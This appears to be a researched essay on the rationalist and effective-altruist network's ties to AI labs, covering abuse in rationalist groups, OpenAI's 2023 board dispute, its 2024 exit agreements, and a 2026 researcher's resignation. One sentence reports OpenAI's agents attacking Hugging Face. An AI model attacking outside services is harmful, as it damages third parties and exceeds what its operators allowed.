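The community published criticism of itself, which is evidence that it was not entirely closed. CFAR described its failures in detail, and Taylor and Alexander argued on a public website. Future Perfect's *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023), by a Vox journalist who considered herself part of the movement, called the stories in TIME "horrifying and infuriating". But Gopalakrishnan took down her EA Forum post after hostile replies, and Taylor had kept quiet for years, largely out of fear.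 The people who most need to publish criticism may not feel secure enough to do so.

### Why some groups became abusive

*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Brennan 2025) is the most careful analysis from inside the community. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, interviewed ten people connected with groups including Leverage, Dill's Burning Man camp and the Zizians, a splinter group tied to six violent deaths. Brennan disclosed that the interviewees included former partners and the father of their child's best friend. These connections helped Brennan get candid answers but may have made it harder to judge the wider community.

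Brennan thinks The Sequences attract people who hope someone will teach them to think perfectly and then give them a part in saving the world. Many of those who joined abusive groups were poor, mentally ill or estranged from their families, so they found it hard to leave. They distrusted ordinary experts but often deferred to someone who seemed to have thought harder. Dill took advantage of this deference. If a follower objected to his behaviour, he consulted several others and sent one who agreed with him to talk to her.

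Groups did better when they had to accomplish something in the outside world. At Benton House, the first rationalist group house, a depressed and unemployed newcomer learned to program and his life improved. At Leverage, some teams spent up to ten hours at a time analysing one another's minds, and many researchers got their work, housing, therapy and friends from the same organisation. Both groups lived together and wanted to save the world, so neither trait is enough to make a group abusive. Brennan advises people to keep work, housing and therapy separate and to have friends who are not rationalists.

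This comparison is more useful than a list of scandals because it includes a group that turned out well, but it can't show that rationalists have more abusive groups than other people do. One interviewee suggested that rationalists are only "more interestingly dysfunctional", since abuse with an unusual philosophical justification attracts more attention.

### The polemics of 2026 and the labs

Gyges (2026) goes much further in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, arguing that the centre of AI safety is a sex cult that Yudkowsky started and that everyone else in the field is in effect a smokescreen for it. Gyges is right that Yudkowsky has had great influence. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". But influence over AI companies is not evidence of a sex cult. TIME and Huet described complaints against several men in different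 settings, and neither described a leader directing members' sex lives. Brennan, admittedly a member of the community, reports that Yudkowsky has kept his distance from organising it and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him.

Gyges also quotes an OpenAI employee, posting as roon, who used the words "sex cult" about Yudkowsky and his allies. In the same exchange, roon called Yudkowsky a good man and one of the century's most powerful philosophers. This shows that the label circulates inside OpenAI, but roon did not claim to have witnessed any abuse. If everyone else in the field is a smokescreen, no evidence about them could count against the theory.

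Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, is closer to the evidence. He calls these people "a social scene" rather than a secret society, with friendships, funding and romances that run through the organisations asking for the public's trust. In December 2025, almost 500 people, including employees of organisations trying to build or contain AI, gathered in a Berkeley music hall for a ceremony about humanity's possible end. Duncan also covers the Zizians, but their case is much weaker evidence about lab staff. Leslie (2025), in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*, points out that the Zizians came to despise mainstream rationalists, and that the extreme groups particularly attracted people who lacked the technical expertise to get jobs in AI safety.

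The main allegations vary in how well they have been confirmed, and none has an established link to staff at OpenAI or Anthropic.

| Allegation | Confirmation or dispute | Link to OpenAI or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dill abused his partners | CFAR found the allegations credible | None known; he volunteered and worked for CFAR |
| Misconduct in the San Francisco house | Women filed two police reports; the man denied it | His employer is not public |
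| A sexual remark to a job candidate | A man acknowledged that the passage was about him | None known |
| Lost job offers after a complaint | One anonymous woman's account | The accused researcher's employer is not public |
| Psychological harm around MIRI | Taylor and Alexander dispute the causes | None known; MIRI is a separate nonprofit |

Some of the accused could still have worked at a lab, since both magazines left most of them unnamed and Huet found that the scene included AI executives and researchers. Even if no lab employee did anything wrong, the allegations matter to the labs because a woman who stopped going to the parties and group houses to avoid someone would have missed conversations where people heard about lab jobs.

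## OpenAI's board dispute of 2023 and exit agreements of 2024

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within five days he was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Two of those directors had close ties to effective altruism, and many people in the technology industry concluded that the movement had staged a coup, which is the strongest claim anyone has made about the network's power inside a frontier lab.

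Much of the evidence comes from the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused Altman and others of abandoning OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Witnesses testified under oath, but Musk's lawyers wanted Altman to look dishonest, while OpenAI's wanted the former directors to look careless or too fond of Anthropic. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI after a three-week trial in 2026, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Neither the jury nor the judge had to decide why the board had fired Altman.

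### The four directors

The board's six members were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the four who signed the document removing Altman on 16 November, as Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

| Director | Main position | Published ties to EA or rationalists |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | Worked at Open Philanthropy, which also gave her Georgetown centre its founding grant |
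| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Sat on the board of Asana, Dustin Moskovitz's software company |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist | None known |

D'Angelo knew effective altruism's largest donor from their time at Facebook, but he doesn't seem to have taken part in the movement himself. A majority took four votes, so Toner and McCauley needed both D'Angelo and Sutskever to act.

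Sutskever is an especially unlikely participant in a plot by effective altruists. In a deposition in October 2025, he said that he had not often dealt with Toner or McCauley and knew only vaguely of Toner's link to Open Philanthropy. In October 2023, weeks before the vote to dismiss Altman, Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to obviously inappropriate for an OpenAI director, and at one point he supported asking her to leave the board.

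The ties may still have mattered indirectly. Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He said in his deposition that removing Altman had not been feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors had left in 2023 for unrelated reasons, which cut the board from nine members to six and raised the share with clear EA ties from two-ninths to a third. If two of Altman's friends had held Toner's and McCauley's seats, Sutskever would probably have kept his complaints to himself. Toner came from the same circle as Holden Karnofsky, who had held Open Philanthropy's original seat, but nobody has shown that anyone put her on the board to remove Altman.

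### Where the complaints came from

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. Probably at D'Angelo's suggestion, the independent directors then asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, who has no published ties to effective altruists or rationalists either.

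Murati had complained before the dispute, describing constant panic and changing priorities in a September 2022 document that Altman apparently received. At the trial, she said her concerns were "completely management related". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite.

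A dinner conversation also led the board to important information about Altman. Founders and investors dining with D'Angelo asked him about OpenAI's start-up fund. He emailed the board to find out how it worked, and the directors learned that Altman owned it, although he had been serving as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Toner gave this account in a deposition quoted by Heath (2026) in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. The informal ties that led to this damaging discovery were part of the ordinary social life of Silicon Valley investors.

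D'Angelo had his own reason to distrust Altman. In April 2023 Altman proposed that D'Angelo leave the board because Quora sold a product that used several companies' language models. The directors had already agreed to disqualify someone only for close involvement with a company training rival frontier models, and Quora did not train any. Toner came to think that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more actively.

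The best-known complaint was that nobody had told the board about ChatGPT before its release. In Hetzner (2024), *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Toner says directors learned of the release on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time and a close associate of Musk, testified that the whole board had been extremely concerned about this. She had reasons to help Musk's case, but she was not part of the EA circle.

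Under cross-examination, Altman denied that he had fostered a toxic culture of lying and called himself honest and trustworthy, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The directors' handling of the evidence is easier to criticise than their sources. Sutskever relied on Murati for several claims about what other executives had said or experienced, and did not think to ask those executives himself. He later said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Field and Lopatto (2026) reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that the board did not pull Altman's or Brockman's personnel files, give either man a chance to respond, or consult Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Sutskever thought the directors rushed because they were inexperienced. The directors trusted a few people heavily, as critics say the Berkeley circle does, but those people were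 senior executives at OpenAI.

### Whether the dispute was about safety

The board's first statement gave no examples of Altman's lack of candour, so people came up with theories about dangerous AI. Emmett Shear, the Twitch co-founder whom the board made interim chief executive that weekend, denied that safety was the reason, The Decoder reported. The Decoder also relayed a report that Sutskever had offered staff two possible explanations: that Altman had given two people the same project, and that he had given two directors different opinions of the same employee. These explanations did not satisfy the hundreds of employees who were by then threatening to resign.

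Toner told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the board had acted because of a lack of trust, not over AI safety (Fortune, 2023). An outside law firm reached a similar conclusion in 2024. Stokel-Walker notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that people still dispute exactly what happened. Zilis testified that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

McCauley's deposition suggests that trust and safety were hard to separate. She agreed that six incidents had contributed to the decision:

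- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He said that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4.
- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without that board's review.
- He did not tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release.
- He misrepresented McCauley as having said that Toner should obviously leave.
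- He misrepresented the legal department as having said that GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review.

Four of the six concern safety reviews or safety expertise. The directors evidently cared whether they could believe what Altman told them about safety checks, though they may not have thought any particular model was about to cause a disaster. A director who feared AI would take a false statement about a safety check more seriously than one who saw the check as paperwork. This is probably the main way Toner's and McCauley's EA backgrounds affected the decision, but it doesn't explain Murati's complaints or the start-up fund.

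The search for a safety expert is better evidence of a closed circle. OpenAI considered Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Christiano had lived with Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy had funded the nonprofit that Hendrycks runs. Toner recalled that Altman generally proposed people with commercial start-up backgrounds, and that he contributed to a deadlock. Each side was recruiting from its own circles. But the four were also among the best-qualified people in a small field, and OpenAI seems to have later accepted one of them. In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of the nonprofit that controls the company.

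### The call with Anthropic

The weekend after the dismissal, OpenAI's board talked to Anthropic about merging the two companies and putting Dario Amodei in charge. The proposed merger looked like the motive to people who already suspected a plot. In Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer led him through the connections from Toner to Open Philanthropy, to Karnofsky, and to Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. These connections are real, but the lawyer produced no message showing that Karnofsky had any part in the talks, and Sutskever did not claim that he had.

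The participants disagree about two important points.

| Question | Sutskever's testimony | Toner's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the first contact? | Either Toner or Anthropic; he did not know which | She was not the one who made the call happen |
| Did the other directors support a merger? | They were much more supportive than he was, Toner most of all | She disagreed that they were supportive |

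Toner published her denial after the deposition came out, and Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* quotes it. At the trial she said that making Amodei chief executive had been "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". The two statements are compatible, because a director can consider an idea without backing it, but she sounds more open to it in the second. Sutskever was remembering a single call from almost two years earlier and could not name everyone on it.

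He and Toner agree that talks took place. By his account, Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the discussions ended very quickly. He was very unhappy about the idea.

Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* reported during the crisis that the board had also approached at least three people besides Amodei about the job: Shear, the former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, and Alex Wang of the data company Scale AI. If the board had been planning to hand OpenAI to its friends at Anthropic, it would not have needed so many alternatives. Amodei had been one of OpenAI's research leaders and ran its closest start-up rival, so directors with no social tie to him might well have called him. Toner's connections could have made it easier to arrange a conversation at short notice, though nobody has documented who arranged it.

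In her October paper, she and her co-authors credited Anthropic with restraint for holding back its chatbot Claude until a rival had released something similar. Many people in the community believed this restraint was a lasting policy and later felt misled. While serving as an OpenAI director, she had publicly given Anthropic the kind of credit she did not think Altman deserved. Her work at Georgetown gave her a professional reason to study such decisions, but she must have known how the praise would look to her colleagues at OpenAI.

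### Why the board lost

More than 750 of OpenAI's about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all. Sutskever had also signed by Monday, 20 November. He explained in his deposition that he thought OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. On 21 November, the directors agreed to bring Altman back. Of the four who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

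At most a few dozen employees refused to sign. If the EA network had been strong among the staff, a substantial group should have refused, or even defended the board. OpenAI employed people with ties to effective altruism, particularly in its safety teams, so many of them must have signed too, unless there were very few of them. The network had two votes on the board but could not secure the staff's support.

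The signatures are a poor measure of what employees thought of Altman, though, because refusing to sign could have cost them a lot of money. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated that weekend that buying out the employees' equity would cost $25 billion, not counting Sutskever's shares. That averages more than $30 million for each of 770 employees, although the founders and early staff surely held much of it. Employees also faced social pressure. Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup".

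Employees also had almost no reason to side with the board, because the directors did not share what they knew. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence and was briefly interim chief executive, could have told them, but she became the first person to sign the letter. Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati testified that the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart and that the board had not followed a process anyone could trust.

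Shear was much closer to the rationalists than most candidates for chief executive. He had spoken publicly about the danger of AI, and Yudkowsky had given him a cameo in his Harry Potter novel. Even so, Bloomberg reported that he planned to resign unless the directors gave him written evidence for their decision to fire Altman.

Altman had his own network. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed him, and he exchanged 78 messages with Murati over 14 hours on the Sunday and Monday. When the old directors were negotiating over their successors, McCauley worried about Bret Taylor, who became the new chair. She recalled Taylor saying that he had known Altman for a long time and had many connections to him. Sutskever, who had just as much reason to be suspicious, testified that he knew of no grounds to doubt Taylor's independence. An inquiry into whether friendships distorted OpenAI's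 governance would need to cover Altman's as well as Toner's.

### How the exit terms became public

The next dispute over trust at OpenAI began when a departing employee refused to sign a legal release. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign this release, in which they promised never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. The company paid its staff partly in equity units. Employees normally own such units outright once they vest, but OpenAI's paperwork required leavers to sign the release within 60 days or lose them.

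Daniel Kokotajlo, who had contributed to AI Impacts before he joined OpenAI's governance team in 2022, left in April 2024. He wrote on LessWrong that he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He said he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, but had taken on no new obligations when he left. The equity he gave up was probably worth at least 85% of his family's net worth. The New York Times later valued the equity at about $1.7 million.

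The community may have made it easier for Kokotajlo to refuse to sign. A researcher whose friends share his fears can expect them to admire such a sacrifice, and has a reasonable chance of finding safety work outside the labs. Kokotajlo later founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. But others in the same circle had signed, including Beth Barnes, who now runs METR, and Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center. Hilton said publicly that he had signed only to avoid losing his vested equity. Community ties alone therefore can't explain Kokotajlo's refusal.

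They also did surprisingly little to spread the news before he spoke. Several former employees who knew the terms worked and socialised among people who worried about OpenAI, yet the terms did not become public for years. They may have told friends in private, but they could have lost millions of dollars if a friend had published the information. In early May 2024 a LessWrong reader asked William Saunders, who had recently left OpenAI's alignment team, to confirm or deny that he had signed such an agreement, and warned that silence would suggest he had. Saunders replied that he had no comment.

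On 17 May Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led a team working to control very powerful AI, had resigned three days earlier, and readers wanted to know why departing staff said so little. Piper quoted Kokotajlo's statement from LessWrong and explained that employees who left could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign the agreement or broke it.

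Piper has long been open about being an effective altruist. She probably understood the significance of Kokotajlo's post sooner than a reporter who did not read LessWrong would have, and former employees may have found her easier to trust. Her ties to the movement did not stop her from publishing messages in 2022 in which Sam Bankman-Fried seemed to dismiss much of his own talk about ethics. It is not public how she met the people who gave her the OpenAI documents, though a mutual acquaintance may have introduced them.

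Altman replied on X the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said that the provision should never have existed and that he had not known about it. He added that this was one of the few times he had been truly embarrassed while running the company.

Piper then obtained more documents, and on 22 May she reported that Altman's signature was on papers from April 2023 that gave OpenAI's holding company broad power over former employees' equity. Other executives had signed letters that set out the terms for leavers. She also reported that the company had pressed people to sign quickly, including one who asked for more time to consult a lawyer. Altman may have signed the papers without reading every clause, so he may have been telling the truth about what he knew. But the papers made it much harder to blame the practice on a junior employee.

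By 23 May, six days after Piper's first article, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not cancel their vested units and was releasing them from the promise not to criticise it, unless the promise had been mutual.

| Step | What depended on community ties | What depended on documents or ordinary reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's refusal | Possibly some encouragement and the prospect of other work | The written terms that he declined |
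| His public statement | A readership on LessWrong that understood the issue | Nothing beyond his own testimony |
| Piper's first article | Her familiarity with LessWrong; perhaps her sources' trust | Checking the terms of the agreement |
| Her second article | Possibly introductions to sources | Signed company papers and messages to leavers |
| OpenAI's reversal | Very little | Publicity and the executives' signatures |

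Social ties mattered most at the start, when someone had to recognize that a former employee's comment was newsworthy. Once Piper had the documents, readers who had never heard of rationalists could judge the story as well as rationalists could.

A smaller dispute arose over Anthropic that summer, when Oliver Habryka of Lightcone wrote on LessWrong that the company had also asked people to sign secret agreements not to criticise it. He said he was confident because of private information he could not share. A few days later Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included them. He regretted that some had been unclear about whether people could mention them, and said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. Habryka's warning had come from a private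 tie, and the reply confirmed at least his main point.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI lab employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo, Saunders and Hilton were among the seven who signed by name. The other six signed anonymously, and four of them still worked at OpenAI.

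They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to accept four principles. A company would not enforce agreements that stop people from criticising it over risks. It would let staff raise concerns anonymously with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It would support open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets. And it would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

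The last principle is the most contentious, because an employee would have to decide that the other channels had failed, and a company could reasonably fear that a mistaken employee would disclose real secrets. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was important, and already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

The New York Times noted that Kokotajlo and others in the group had ties to effective altruism. Shared acquaintances probably helped them find one another, since an employee can't safely ask everyone in the office to sign a public complaint. But the letter also had the support of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, eminent computer scientists who did not owe their positions to the Berkeley scene. The signatories' lawyer was Lawrence Lessig of Harvard. Any reader of Piper's articles could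 check the signatories' most concrete grievance.

### Why the critics won in 2024

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023 but lost the dispute within five days, while the former employees of 2024 had no power over OpenAI and got most of what they wanted in about a week. The obvious explanation is that the former employees' supporters published their evidence, while the directors asked people to trust them. Sutskever had sent his memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak, so hardly anyone could read the case for removing Altman while it could still have affected the outcome.

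Money probably explains at least as much. In November 2023 the staff stood to lose their equity if the board won. In May 2024 they could lose it when they eventually left, if OpenAI kept its exit terms. OpenAI could drop a clause easily, whereas replacing Altman might have broken up the company. The directors would have had a better argument if they had released Sutskever's whole memo on the first day, but they might still have lost.

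By October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, over their contact with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) relays reports that the company checked their personal phones and found Signal chats with Greenblatt that used disappearing messages. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers said they had never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

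This looks like the kind of informal channel between a lab and its critics that the Berkeley circle makes possible. It may have carried only ordinary talk between researchers working on the same problems. Twenty Democratic members of Congress wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. If the messages are gone, OpenAI and the researchers will find it equally hard to prove whether the researchers kept the company's secrets.

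## Jacob Coxon's resignation in 2026 and the claim that a network staged it

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Within days the post had more than 100 million views, and critics were claiming that effective altruists had staged the resignation.

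If the critics are right, the network that helps its members find jobs and grants can also place a sympathiser inside a lab and turn his resignation into a political event.

### What Coxon said and who agreed

In a seven-post thread, Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound calm in the press admit in private to being afraid. He thought the labs' safety work was too weak for the pressure the companies were under, though he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He believed researchers kept going because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

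Coxon said he was leaving the industry and urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that posts like his leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. The one remedy Coxon mentioned was a temporary ban on making models more capable, which he said might be necessary.

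Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), cites a Daily Caller report that he joined in July, which would mean he was there for ten weeks at most. Either way, most of his experience at frontier labs came from OpenAI.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he replied the same night. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Two Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said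 only that the time called for "extreme caution" and did not call his employer irresponsible.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The next day he told CNN, as quoted by paddo, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Both men feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement, but they disagreed about what to do. Amodei wrote that pacing development did not mean halting training or technical progress, while Coxon thought a halt to new capabilities might be needed. Coxon had also written that nobody should launch the last stage of AI development "from a private company's Slack", but under Amodei's plan Anthropic would still set its own pace.

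Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", according to paddo. That now looks too harsh, because the essay invited outside evaluators into the labs and Anthropic widened METR's access the following month. It is unclear whether Coxon's post had anything to do with this.

### Why this warning spread

By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about 1 million in two days. Leike was much more senior than Coxon and gave a very similar warning.

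These figures weaken the claim that a network produced Coxon's audience. The funders and policy groups that critics name existed in 2024 and in February 2026, and they had just as much reason to promote Leike and Sharma. A better-organised campaign could explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain an audience 28 times the size of Leike's.

In the meantime, polls showed that majorities had turned against new data centres in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% of Americans opposed having one nearby. Many opponents were worried about their electricity bills rather than extinction, but they were ready to think badly of AI companies. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing development. News that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had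 also kept the subject in the headlines.

The replies from colleagues probably also helped. paddo thinks they were the main cause, because labs had usually stayed silent after earlier resignations. He borrows Zvi Mowshowitz's description of the episode as a preference cascade, in which people admit to a belief they already held once they see others admitting to it. Lichtenberg prefers Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's concept of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it.

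Both could have happened. The public learned something about Anthropic when Hubinger said what he believed, but learned nothing more about AI when the post reached its hundred-millionth viewer. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not a reason to believe Coxon or to doubt him.

### Who called it a campaign

The venture capitalist David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, had made a broad version of the accusation in November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he claimed that Open Philanthropy's money had bought a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The comparison is very weak evidence for his claim, because the two countries differ in their press, politics and economies as well as in effective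 altruist spending.

Sacks has a better case that the money pays for some public communication. *Return of Private Foundation*, the tax return of Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures Foundation for the year to June 2023, lists $1 million for videos on topics related to effective altruism. But Sacks was speaking ten months before Coxon resigned, so his remarks can't show that anyone arranged the resignation.

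*Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) quotes Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, calling Coxon's thread the start of "a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". Thayer said that accounts belonging to "AI doomers" had spread the thread in its first minutes, when X's algorithm is most sensitive to attention. He linked these accounts to Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donors, Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, are investors in Anthropic. He also found it suspicious that Coxon had spoken so close to the release of a radical AI bill.

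Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, replied that someone had long been preparing the ground for this "psy op" and that Coxon was "just the match that lit the fire".

Critics have offered two motives for such a campaign that are hard to reconcile. Some say the labs want the public to be afraid because fear excites investors and leads to rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Thayer says the aim is regulation severe enough to destroy the industry. Moskovitz and Tallinn would lose a great deal of money if that happened. They might accept the loss because they sincerely fear AI, but then their Anthropic shares would not be evidence of a hidden motive.

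The argument from timing is also weak. Bernie Sanders was already drafting his bill to pause AI development, and after a summer of security incidents, there would probably have been some AI proposal in almost any week. The politicians who responded were also not all Democrats. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell".

The most detailed case for the claim came a week after the resignation, in Goertzel (2026), *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. Goertzel, an AI researcher who wants to build artificial general intelligence, argues that Coxon was already a committed "doomer" when he joined the labs, rather than someone who became frightened by his work. In Goertzel's account, Coxon joined to change the labs from inside and then chose the best moment to leave. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear was heartfelt and that he was technically able.

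| Claim | Best record | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House in 2021 | The college's own list of fellows | Confirmed |
| Newspeak House took money from EA funds | Goertzel's statement that it "reportedly" did | Unconfirmed |
| A Moskovitz foundation gave Coxon $20,159 in 2022 | The Capital Research Center's reading of tax filings | Plausible but unconfirmed |
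| Coxon spoke to a newspaper before he posted | A Wall Street Journal article published before the thread | Very likely |
| Policy groups arranged to promote the thread | Reposts within minutes | Possible; speed alone cannot prove it |
| A publicity firm helped him | None known | Unsupported |

### Coxon's earlier ties

Newspeak House, which calls itself a college of political technology, is in London and lists Coxon in its 2021 fellowship cohort with the description "Applying mathematics and data science to inefficient markets". The fellowship is meant to help mid-career technologists understand British civic life and then start projects or take up positions in important institutions. Others in his cohort were studying discrimination in the rental market, long-lasting refugee settlements and the causes of environmental problems.

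His entry does not mention AI or effective altruism. An entry in the next year's cohort lists effective altruism as an interest, so the college had some contact with the movement and its fellows felt free to mention it. Even if EA funds did support Newspeak House, that would be weak evidence of what any particular fellow believed. The fellowship shows little more than that Coxon was interested in how technology affects public life before he worked on language models.

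The scholarship would be a more significant tie. In February 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended about $4.83 million over two years for people early in their careers who wanted to study or work on improving the long-term future. Longterm Wiki's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* reproduces the funder's description. Applicants had probably already thought about threats to humanity's survival, and many would have counted AI among them.

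Goertzel called the exact figure of $20,159 "online gossip" because he mistakenly thought the records naming recipients were no longer public. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* provides the foundation's tax filings from 2013 to 2024, and the return for July 2022 to June 2023 names scholarship holders and the amounts they received. Some held awards from a "long-term future scholarship program", the name Goertzel gives. An award paid in early 2022 would appear in the previous year's return. The claim is precise enough to check against the original entry, which Goertzel does not reproduce.

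The amount, $20,159, is also believable, since scholarships in the same return include one of $6,158 and another of $106,200. The programme announced in 2022 could have paid for about 240 awards of that size, so a recipient need not have known anyone at the foundation or owed it a favour four years later. Good Ventures paid out about $321 million in grants in the year to June 2023, including $9 million to the US Agency for International Development, so receiving its money is weak evidence that someone belongs to a conspiracy.

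If Coxon did receive the scholarship, Goertzel is right that he had contact with effective altruism before he joined a frontier lab, but this would not show that anyone sent him there. Goertzel's evidence that someone did is that 80,000 Hours has encouraged people to take jobs at the labs and influence them from within, but thousands of people have read that advice. Coxon would also have been an odd person to send, because he spent three years helping to make models more capable. He had studied mathematics at Cambridge and won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is enough to explain why two labs wanted to hire him.

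None of these alleged ties involves Bay Area social life. There appears to be no public evidence that Coxon lived in a Berkeley group house, attended a CFAR workshop or got either of his jobs through a friend. He allegedly joined the network through a college in London and a scholarship from a large foundation, which both took applications from strangers. The clearest link to the older Berkeley circle is Hubinger, who had worked at MIRI and who stayed at Anthropic.

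### Help with publicity

Coxon planned how to announce his resignation. According to paddo, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive article quoting him 18 minutes before his thread appeared. He must have spoken to the newspaper beforehand, and they had probably agreed on a time. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, an article for marketers, says this turned a staff departure into, in effect, "a coordinated public announcement".

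Such arrangements are common. A person who wants to criticise a powerful employer has good reason to have a newspaper check the story first, and companies release their own news in much the same way. paddo notes that Amodei's essay four days later also had a coordinated launch, involving four chief executives.

The early reposts are harder to interpret. Three accounts that specialise in AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes, and someone may have told them it was coming. But the article had been online for 18 minutes when Coxon posted, and people who follow AI policy professionally would have been looking for anything he wrote. Messages sent before the article came out could settle the question, but none have been published.

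The allegation about a publicity firm is less well supported. There appears to be no public record of a contract, a payment or even a firm's name. Thayer's phrase "PR operation" could describe paid professionals or a few sympathetic people who had agreed to share a post.

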